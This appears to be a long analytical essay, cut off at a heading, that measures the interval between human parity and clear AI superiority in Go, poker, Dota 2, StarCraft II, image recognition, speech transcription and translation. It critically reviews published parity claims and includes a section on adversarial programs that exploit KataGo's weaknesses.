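Like odds games in chess, handicap games measure AI's lead over people more directly. In January 2018, FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie after giving him two stones. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that FineArt had won 30 of 34 such games against professionals. In an interview in Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse estimates that FineArt still wins about 90% of these games, which are casual and allow about a minute per move. He values the handicap at about 18 points of territory.

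Professionals have won some notable games, including one in November 2018 in which Li Qincheng beat FineArt after receiving a two-stone handicap. A poster in the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) recalls that Li also gave the program the 7½ points that Black normally concedes for moving first in an even game. If so, Li's net advantage was only about 11 points.

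The most serious test came in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, with a two-stone head start. Shin lost the first game, then won by 4½ and 11½ points. According to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, Shin began the last game with a 99% chance of winning. This figure presumably assumes that both sides play equally well from then on, so KataGo needed a large advantage in skill to win even one of the three games.

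If professionals win 10% of two-stone games, a player of that level would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. But Shin is better than most professionals and played under favourable conditions. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says Shin had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Morse adds that the organisers had toned down the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games.

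DeepMind never played handicap games against people. In an online discussion quoted in *AlphaGo second paper released*, the project's lead researcher, David Silver, said that Master had beaten AlphaGo Lee after giving it three stones. Silver added caveats, and Shin's result is a reason to doubt that Master could have given Lee Sedol three stones as well.

There may also be little room for larger handicaps. According to a poster in *Code Name* (2026), the great player Go Seigen said that the result of a game against God with a two-stone handicap would be uncertain, but that three stones would almost certainly be enough. If that is roughly right, a program that can give two stones already has close to the maximum possible lead.

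### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In all these games, the programs played people who were trying to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict replies during its search, so it looked for moves that KataGo would answer badly, even if a good player would answer them well.

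The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search by inducing it to pass too early. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any person. It won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

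Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the adversary still lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records. Without computer help, Pelrine used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS in more than 90% of games. In one of those wins, the bot had nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone.

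KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a newer KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested stronger versions of this defence and two others, training new adversaries against each.

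| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| The same nine rounds, different adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

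The defences helped. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds of training won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But every defended program still lost far too often to a weak opponent, mostly through variations of the ring attack that people find easy to handle. The vision transformer result suggests that the usual network design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter strategies it would not use.

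An Elo rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Here the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. A program with a high average score can therefore still make terrible mistakes against an unusual opponent.

Whether this refutes the claim of superiority depends on what counts as fair conditions. The adversary practised against a program that could not learn from its losses, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in the three years since KataGo's release. But a person who lost this way would soon learn to avoid it. KataGo is clearly superior in ordinary play, but its worst-case play was still below human level in mid-2024.

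### The length of the interval

All the intervals below start with the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016.

| Test | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The best people stop winning even games | Master's 60 online wins, January 2017 | about 10 months |
| The same, in a formal match | Ke Jie loses 3–0, May 2017 | about 14 months |
| A lead of 400 rating points | Around June 2016 (interpolated) | about 3 months |
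| Professionals usually lose with two stones in casual games | FineArt wins 30 of 34, January 2018 | about 22 months |
| The best player loses with two stones in a slow match | Not reached by July 2026 | more than 10 years, open |
| People cannot win by exploiting a known weakness | Not reached by mid-2024 | more than 8 years, open |

The best single estimate is about one year. Counting from the Fan Hui match would add five months, but Fan was not one of the best players. The 400-point estimate is the least reliable of the six because it assumes that AlphaGo improved steadily between March 2016 and January 2017 and that DeepMind's ratings are comparable with human ones.

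## Poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and most of the map is hidden in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, whereas chess and Go players can see the whole board. AI systems beat leading professionals at all three games between 2017 and 2019. In two-player poker, AI went from a nearly even match to a clear lead over long matches within about two years. In the two video games, the developers stopped soon after these wins, so the time from parity to clear superhuman performance was never measured.

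### Hidden cards and regret

Suppose a poker player bets 100 chips into a pot of 100 on the last round. The opponent must put in 100 to win 200, so calling with a hand that beats only a bluff breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always fold such hands if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often. The right play with one hand depends on what the player would have done with every other hand, so the search methods used in chess do not carry over directly.

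Poker programs instead look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average if the players take turns as dealer. The standard way to approximate one is counterfactual regret minimisation:

1. The program plays against itself, at first choosing at random.
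2. At each decision, it calculates how much more each action would have won than its current mix of actions. This difference is the action's regret. The calculation is counterfactual because it assumes the player was trying to reach that decision.
3. It adds up the regrets over time and chooses each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. If raising has a total of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds.
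4. It repeats this many times. The average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

### Limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Limit hold'em fixes bet sizes, which keeps the two-player game to just under 10^14 decision points. Polaris, a University of Alberta program from 2007, narrowly lost to two professionals and later beat a team of six, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) dates the team win to 2008. In January 2015 another Alberta program, Cepheus, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, meaning no opponent could expect to beat it by more than a negligible amount.

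Cepheus became practically unbeatable with a fixed strategy, although the developers of an earlier Alberta program had concluded that surpassing all human players would almost certainly require modelling each opponent's habits. An unbeatable program does not necessarily win by a large margin, and programs may have been well ahead of people before 2015. The seven years from Polaris's win to Cepheus are only a rough guide to the time between parity and clear superhuman performance.

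### No-limit hold'em

The two-player game has more than 10^160 decision points when players can choose how much to bet. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb/g sizable.

In 2015 Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls this a statistical tie, though it is a heavy defeat by professional standards. Both descriptions are reasonable, because luck can hide a large difference in skill even over that many hands. To make the game small enough to solve, programs like Claudico treated similar hands and bets as identical, which lost information.

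DeepStack, developed by researchers in Alberta and Prague, instead worked out a new strategy at every decision. It looked only a few actions ahead and used a neural network, trained on millions of random poker situations, to estimate what each possible hand would be worth from that point. This left about 10^7 decision points, which one graphics card could process in under five seconds.

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), more than four standard errors above zero. After a correction that removed much of the luck, the margin was 486 mbb/g, more than 20 standard errors above zero. Eleven players finished the 3,000 hands Moravčík and colleagues had asked for. By the corrected estimates, all eleven lost, ten of them by statistically significant margins. DeepStack beat these eleven by 394 mbb/g,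 so the players who stopped early raised its overall margin.

The volunteers described themselves as professionals but were not necessarily among the best at two-player poker. Libratus, Claudico's successor, played stronger opponents in January 2017, beating four specialists in the two-player game over 20 days. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes the margin as high. Together, the two results are strong evidence that programs were clearly superior to human players by early 2017.

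People can still win many sessions against a clearly superior poker program. DeepStack gained about half a big blind per hand on average, but its results imply a standard deviation of roughly 25 big blinds per hand. If the totals are roughly normally distributed, a player losing at that rate would still be ahead about 42% of the time after 100 hands and about 14% of the time after 3,000. It therefore takes many thousands of hands before the best people "almost never match the system".

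DeepStack also did well in a test of its worst-case play, the kind of test KataGo later failed in Go. Moravčík and colleagues used an attacking program that was given its opponent's exact probabilities of taking each action. The attacker beat three older-style programs by 3,302 to 4,675 mbb/g, so each would have lost far less by folding every hand. It lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb/g. A better attacker might find a weakness, but this result is stronger evidence of robustness than wins over people who had only 3,000 hands to look for one.

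In 2019, Pluribus, developed by Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, decisively beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. With several opponents, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees breaking even, so success in the two-player game did not ensure this result. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* lists no earlier six-player no-limit match near parity, so there is no starting point for measuring an interval.

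### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and games last about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, in which copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game. It learned by playing against itself, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Early in training it favoured large battles, and it could not recover if the other team avoided them and got ahead.

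OpenAI's Dota 2 system failed to beat professionals in 2018, even in a simplified version of the game, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. This supports parity but not much more, since a team evenly matched with OG would win 2–0 a quarter of the time.

The match also used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. There are about 4.9 million ways to choose two teams of five from 17 heroes, and more than four billion times as many from 117. The developers' scripts, rather than the network, decided which items to buy. Berner and colleagues put the system's average reaction time at 217 milliseconds, against about 250 for a typical person. The system also received all the available information at once instead of having to click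 around the map for it.

A few days after the match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, it won 99.0%. The 42 human wins were shared by 29 of the 3,193 teams, so at least one team won more than once. That team may have found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly, or it may just have been a strong team that played many games. A 99% win rate against the public is little help in estimating OpenAI Five's margin over the best professionals.

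OpenAI then trained a new version, called Rerun, from scratch on the final form of the game. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, a lead of over 670 Elo points. If OpenAI Five was about as good as OG, and Rerun's lead would also hold against human players, AI went from parity to clear superiority in two or three months. The attacks on KataGo show that the second assumption is risky. Berner and colleagues stopped training Rerun once it had passed OpenAI Five.

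### AlphaStar's first matches

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about two decades to get from beginner level in 1998 to a high professional level.

In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the results the following month, when MaNa played another version live and won. A commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) objected to combining these results. The versions that won all ten games could see every visible part of the map at once, while the one that lost had to move a camera around as a human player does.

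The ten wins also did not show that AlphaStar had matched the best players. TLO was not playing his usual race (one of three factions with different units), and MaNa had finished about 13th in a 2018 championship circuit. Both players faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, which gave them little chance to learn its weaknesses.

Critics also said that AlphaStar won through superhuman speed. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390, and attributed its wins to better decisions. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game and consisted mostly of switching between groups of units without giving orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when each action mattered. In 15 recorded games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of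 a player exceeding 450 useful actions a minute over five seconds of combat. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every win over MaNa. Its speed probably had a substantial effect on the results, though nobody knows whether AlphaStar would have lost without that speed.

The camera version's defeat is equally hard to interpret. It had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa. It might have lost because of the camera, the shorter training, or a flaw that all the versions shared.

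### AlphaStar under stricter limits

DeepMind then required AlphaStar to use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. It also changed the training, because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle, so a program that plays only itself may keep changing without improving. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league that included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. All of them started by imitating human games, which alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players.

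In mid-2019 the new AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European server. It ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players, which left about 180 it did not outrank. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranked opponents, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* says that 50 to 100 players could still beat it.

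TLO was one of the people rated higher. Vinyals and colleagues calculated his rating as about 6,335 and give a formula for turning rating differences into chances of winning:

| AlphaStar's race | AlphaStar's rating | TLO's expected chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 54% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 69% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 81% |

A few months after AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0, a version playing under fairer conditions would have been a slight to heavy underdog against him. Its ratings may still overstate its strength, because most opponents did not know they were facing a program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Korzekwa describes games in which it trapped itself in its own base or stuck with a failing plan.

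The best evidence of parity came at the BlizzCon convention in November 2019, where a newer version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1. Serral was not using his own equipment, and another player there reportedly won seven of ten games against AlphaStar. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol by the same score, but AlphaStar had no follow-up comparable to AlphaGo's 60 online wins.

### What an early stop leaves unknown

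DeepMind had declared the StarCraft II challenge complete before AlphaStar faced Serral. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs, disagreed. He told Scientific American that the game was nowhere near solved and that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies. Longer matches against professionals who could study its games would have tested that vulnerability.

Stopping after a win also makes the record look better than it should. If two equal sides play three matches, each side has about an 88% chance of winning at least one. A developer who keeps arranging matches until the first win will probably get one even if its AI is no better than its opponents.

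Later matches cannot fully fill the gap. If a new system beat every StarCraft professional today, that would show only that AI had become clearly superior by now, and the interval would include years in which neither DeepMind nor OpenAI was trying to improve its player. Old systems are also hard to retest because the games change. OpenAI had to adapt OpenAI Five to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG, whereas a chess program from 1997 can still play by today's rules.

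### The length of the intervals

| Game | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit hold'em | Polaris beats a team of professionals, 2008 | Cepheus essentially solves the game, January 2015 | about 7 years, possibly less |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | Claudico's loss, 2015 | Libratus beats four specialists, January 2017 | at most about 2 years |
| Dota 2 with 17 heroes | OpenAI Five beats OG, April 2019 | Not shown against people | unmeasured; 2 to 3 months if Rerun's lead carried over |
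| StarCraft II | AlphaStar beats Serral, November 2019 | Not shown | unmeasured |

The no-limit figure is a maximum because Claudico was probably still behind the professionals. Counting from DeepStack's first games in November 2016 would shorten the interval to about two months, but DeepStack was already well past parity with its own opponents by then. Counting limit hold'em from Polaris's narrow loss in 2007 would add a year.

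If parity in StarCraft II is dated to AlphaStar's win over MaNa in December 2018, it comes before the months in which AlphaStar, playing under stricter limits, was rated below TLO. OpenAI Five never reached parity in Dota 2 with all 117 heroes, so there is no interval to measure for that version of the game.

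## Image recognition and speech transcription

Researchers in image recognition and speech transcription declared human parity when a system's error rate on one benchmark fell below a human error rate, since these tasks have no winner or loser. They did so in 2015 for images and 2016 for speech. Each claim depended on how the human error rate was measured, and later measurements of people were less favourable to the machines.

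### One person's score on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs from the internet. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, after training on about 1.2 million examples. The official measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label.

The best error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won. Andrej Karpathy then tested how well a person would do. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), he explains why people do not score 100%. A person taking the test has to choose from 1,000 classes, whereas the people who labelled the images only had to confirm one. To collect pictures of Border terriers, for example, the organisers searched the internet for that name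 and asked people whether each result showed one. Some images also contain objects from several classes.

Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute, with 13 example pictures of each class to consult. His error rate was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images, according to Russakovsky (2014), a history of the contest. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0%.

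About 37% of Karpathy's errors were confusions between similar classes, such as the contest's more than 100 dog breeds. Another 24% occurred because he didn't realise that the right class was on the list. More practice would probably have reduced both kinds of error. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of Karpathy's. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong 2.4% of the time, while GoogLeNet's error rate was 4.9%.

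### The 2015 claim

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, February 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% from a combination of six neural networks. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, announced that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" on this task. The researchers were more careful, writing that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases that people find trivial.

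The evidence that machines had surpassed people was weak even for ImageNet. Karpathy made 76 errors in 1,500 images, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. The machine led by less than 0.2 points, so it may have been about as accurate as Karpathy, a single person who had practised on 500 images.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes Karpathy's score as the trained human level and estimates that programs needed three years to get there from the untrained level. The untrained level comes from five volunteers, including the researchers themselves, who got between 74% and 89% of images right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 contest, got about 85%, passing the median volunteer but not the best one. For the end of the period, AI Impacts uses a 4.5% error rate from a later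 Microsoft system, which does not change the year. Three years is much shorter than the decades that chess and Go took, but the trained level here is far below the best human performance.

### New photographs and trained people

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test photographs by closely following the original procedure. Image-recognition programs' accuracy fell by between 11% and 14% on the new photographs. The programs may have adapted to the old test, or the new photographs may just have been harder.

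Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested people on both sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers trained for about two months. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog show judge. Each then labelled 1,000 of the original photographs and 1,000 of the new ones, and could refer to 100 examples of every class.

They also changed the scoring. Top-5 error is too lenient for similar classes, because a program that recognizes a turtle can name all five turtle classes. Allowing one guess and accepting only one label is too strict, because about a fifth of the images have more than one valid label. Shankar and colleagues allowed one guess and accepted any label that reviewers had judged correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

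| | Original photographs | New photographs | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard older model | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best model, 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Weakest of the five people | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Best of the five people | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

By this measure, the five people were 3% to 9% better than the systems of early 2015, so the claim made that year was about five years early. The best model of 2020 beat two of the five people on the original photographs. Shankar and colleagues describe the latest models as on par with their best labeller, although their own statistical test put that person slightly ahead (p = 0.037). On the new photographs, the best model's score fell by about six points, while no person's score changed by more than one point, and all five people beat the model.

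The five people made most of their errors on animals. All five misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 object classes, each person scored higher than every model in the table.

The test could have favoured people in two ways. Three of the five had helped label the test photographs, though they stayed away from them for six months afterwards, and the best labeller was not among the three. The five also reviewed which answers to accept, but they judged their own answers and the programs' together, without seeing which were their own. Few people would do this well without such preparation, so the scores are a better starting point for a parity interval.

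### Errors in the answer key

Programs trained on ImageNet learn, in part, the patterns of error in its labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that the official label often names something other than what people consider the main object. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected more careful labels and found that recent progress looked substantially smaller when measured against them. The original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones.

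Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the images of 625 classes, leaving out most of the difficult animals. Their annotators rejected the original label for about 14% of the images, including 4% that fit none of the 1,000 classes. A program that gave a label the annotators accepted whenever one existed could therefore match the original labels on at most about 90% of images. EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, matched them on 90.1%. On nearly 6% of images, EVA-02 gave an original label that the annotators had rejected, so it had probably learned some of the original labelling mistakes.

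GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored six points higher under the new labels, while EVA-02's score did not improve. The new labels also contain errors. When annotators rechecked images on which GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, they adopted or added its answer for about half of the images with a single label.

Some of the remaining errors are real mistakes by the models, not faults in the answer key. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review of the best models' supposed mistakes on images with several valid labels. Nearly half were valid answers, but human reviewers could readily recognise about 40% as errors.

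### Why a high score cannot show a large lead

The best person in Shankar and colleagues' test made 27 errors on 1,000 original photographs, so a perfect program could have beaten that person by only 2.7 percentage points. In chess, small differences in move quality add up over a game, and a slightly less accurate player can lose nearly every time. ImageNet instead scores each photograph separately, and most are easy for both people and programs.

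If a program makes 10 errors per 1,000 images and the best person makes 27, the program will win more than 99% of contests over 1,000 images, assuming their errors are independent. Yet on a single image, both will be right at least 96% of the time. Whether the best people "almost never match the system" therefore depends on whether a contest consists of one image or 1,000. If 4% of the test's labels were wrong, the person would also seem to make only about 1.3 times as many errors as the program, instead of 2.7 times.

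Ratios of error rates are more informative than differences in accuracy, provided the answer key is accurate enough. The blogger srconstantin first concluded that progress on ImageNet was slowing as programs reached human level, then withdrew the claim. On a logarithmic scale of error rates, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady apart from a jump in 2012, when deep learning arrived.

### Distorted images

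Models have more room to outscore people on unusual or damaged images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise, which they had to sort into 16 everyday categories. The best models beat people on most of the sets, and the largest gains came from training on more images. But people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. The models had therefore matched what people can recognise at a glance, which is less than they can recognise with time to look.

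Models trained on much of the internet have seen many blurred and noisy images, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that are rare online. It compared 58 specialised vision models and two general-purpose ones with 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and could earn bonuses for accuracy.

The best models roughly matched the best student on three distortions, which rebuilt the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, broke it into bent vertical lines, or shifted parts of it sideways. People still beat every model when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. The best model was far ahead of the best student on the other three distortions, which covered the picture with stickers, covered it with geometric shapes, or changed its brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

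Li and colleagues picked the best model and the best student separately for each condition, so the results may not describe any single model. They also suspect that models used cues such as background pixels. Using such cues is legitimate, but it may not help where the background reveals little about the object. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 data and found that models usually beat people on clear images but often lost to them on heavily blurred ones.

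### Word error rate

The standard measure for speech is word error rate. It compares a transcript with a reference transcript and counts wrong, missing and extra words:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the reference

Suppose the reference is "I will call you back at noon on Friday morning" and the system writes "I will tell you back at the noon Friday morning". The system's version has one wrong word ("tell"), one missing word ("on") and one extra word ("the"). That is three errors against ten reference words, an error rate of 30%.

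Word error rate treats all words as equally important, and it depends on how the reference transcript handles casual speech. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) gives an example in which the transcriber wrote "yup" and the program wrote "yep", which counts as a 100% error on a one-word utterance. In a manual check of about 200 utterances, a third of the automatic transcripts differed from the human ones but were still accurate enough for many uses. In 42%, the program had made the transcriber's wording more complete or grammatical. Some of those changes are real errors, since a transcript should record what people said.

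### The Switchboard claim

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, October 2016) compared a Microsoft system with professional transcribers on two collections of telephone calls. In Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. Its companion set, CallHome, has calls between friends and relatives.

| | Professional transcribers | Microsoft's system |
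|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| CallHome | 11.3% | 11.0% |

The system combined several neural networks, and its lead was tiny. Researchers at IBM doubted Microsoft's figures for human performance and ran their own transcription test. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but that nobody had achieved it yet, and that it was "a distant dream" on CallHome, which contains calls between friends. People can evidently transcribe such calls much better than Microsoft's transcribers did.

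The IBM team also explained that CallHome was so much harder for machines because almost all the available training recordings resembled Switchboard, and few contained conversations like CallHome's. ImageNet programs had the same problem with new photographs. Microsoft researchers returned to the subject in August 2017 with *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, which examined the kinds of mistakes as well as their number.

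Alex Waibel and others later claimed "super-human performance" on conversational speech, in a paper that *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites. But professional transcribers disagree with the reference transcript on about one word in twenty, so it is hard to tell how much of a small lead comes from more accurate recognition and how much from closer agreement with the reference's conventions.

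### Speech outside the benchmark

*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) provides the most useful recent comparison. It compares automatic and human transcripts of 599 clips from American religious radio, 100 of which a second person also transcribed. The machine differed from the human reference on 5.14% of words, and the two people differed from each other on 2.57%. The paper describes the gap as modest.

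The gap between human and machine error rates may be larger than it looks, because disagreement between two people includes the errors of both. If each person errs on about 1.3% of words and they rarely make the same error, they will disagree on about 2.6%. The machine's 5.14% disagreement with a person also includes that person's 1.3%, which leaves about 3.9% for the machine, three times the human rate. This estimate assumes that the 100 clips were typical of the rest. A team with a huge archive to transcribe may also have chosen a cheap system over the most accurate one.

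Damaged audio can be harder still for machines. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared people and programs at transcribing licence plate numbers from degraded radio recordings. People beat Google's recogniser under every condition. A program based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, beat people when the interruptions were short and the radio used a particular speech compression method. The difference between people and machines grew as the interruptions became longer. Licence plates are an unusually demanding test because the surrounding words don't help in guessing a missing letter.

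Accent and language also affect transcription accuracy, although the figures below have no human scores for comparison. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested seven transcription services on videos with standard American and other accents. The worst service, Google Meet, had an average error rate of 31% on fairly clear recordings. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November test of dictation systems, Google's Gemini had an error rate of 6.9% on quiet English recordings and 10.7% on other languages.

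The same test shows how unreliable small differences can be. Gemini apparently made fewer errors with a fan running (2.6%) than in quiet. More than half of its errors in quiet were extra words, but its transcripts were scored against the script that speakers were supposed to read, so speakers may really have said some of those words.

### The length of the intervals

| Task | Start | End | Length |
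|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet photographs | Best models about match the best trained person, 2020 | Not shown | unmeasured |
| Distorted images, three types | Best models beat people at a glance on most older distortions, 2021 | Best model far ahead of the best of 19 people, 2025 | about 4 years |
| Distorted images, three other types | Best models match the best of 19 people, 2025 | Not shown | unmeasured |
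| Switchboard calls | Microsoft's system matches professional transcribers, October 2016 | Not shown convincingly | unmeasured |
| Radio broadcasts | Not reached in the 2026 comparison | None | not begun |

The four-year figure is the only complete interval in the table, and it is rough because the two tests used different distortions and gave people different amounts of time. Models may also have been far ahead on the three types before anybody tested them, which would make the true interval shorter.

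Any interval for ImageNet would be five years longer if it started from the 2015 claim of parity, but trained people were still clearly better then. If parity must also hold on new photographs, the interval starts after 2020. For speech, accepting the IBM team's objection moves the start on Switchboard to 2017 or later. An interval starting from Microsoft's claim would already exceed ten years if machines are still not clearly superior on such calls, but error rates on the benchmark are too close to their floor to show whether they are.

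## Machine translation

A sentence can have many good translations, so there is no answer key like those for labeling photographs or transcribing telephone calls. Researchers therefore ask people to judge human and machine translations, and the result depends heavily on who the judges are and what they see. A new measurement of human transcribers cast doubt on Microsoft's claim of parity in speech recognition. Researchers challenged a similar claim about translation by changing the judges and showing them more of the text.

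### Microsoft's 2018 claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., March 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators and significantly better than amateurs hired online. The test set came from WMT, a yearly conference that has run translation contests since 2006. Bilingual crowd workers scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100 against the Chinese original, without seeing the rest of the article.

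Hassan and colleagues defined parity in two ways. The first definition is met if a bilingual judge considers a machine's translation equivalent in quality to a person's. The second, which they could test, requires only that the scores of the human and machine translations show no statistically significant difference.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose human translations are really 3 points better, and the gap between the human and machine scores for a sentence has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 sentences, the standard error is 30 / √100 = 3 points, so a measured gap would have to be about 6 points or more to count as significant. The test would miss the real difference about 83% of the time, and the developer could announce parity. With 2,000 sentences, it would miss the difference less than 1% of the time.

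By this definition, a developer can reach parity by testing less or by hiring careless judges, whose scores are noisier. A better test would set in advance how large a difference matters, say 2 points, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. Intervals of −1 to +1.5 and −7 to +5 both show no significant difference, but only the first would support parity. Even a very large sample does not help if the judges cannot see the errors.

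### Two re-tests

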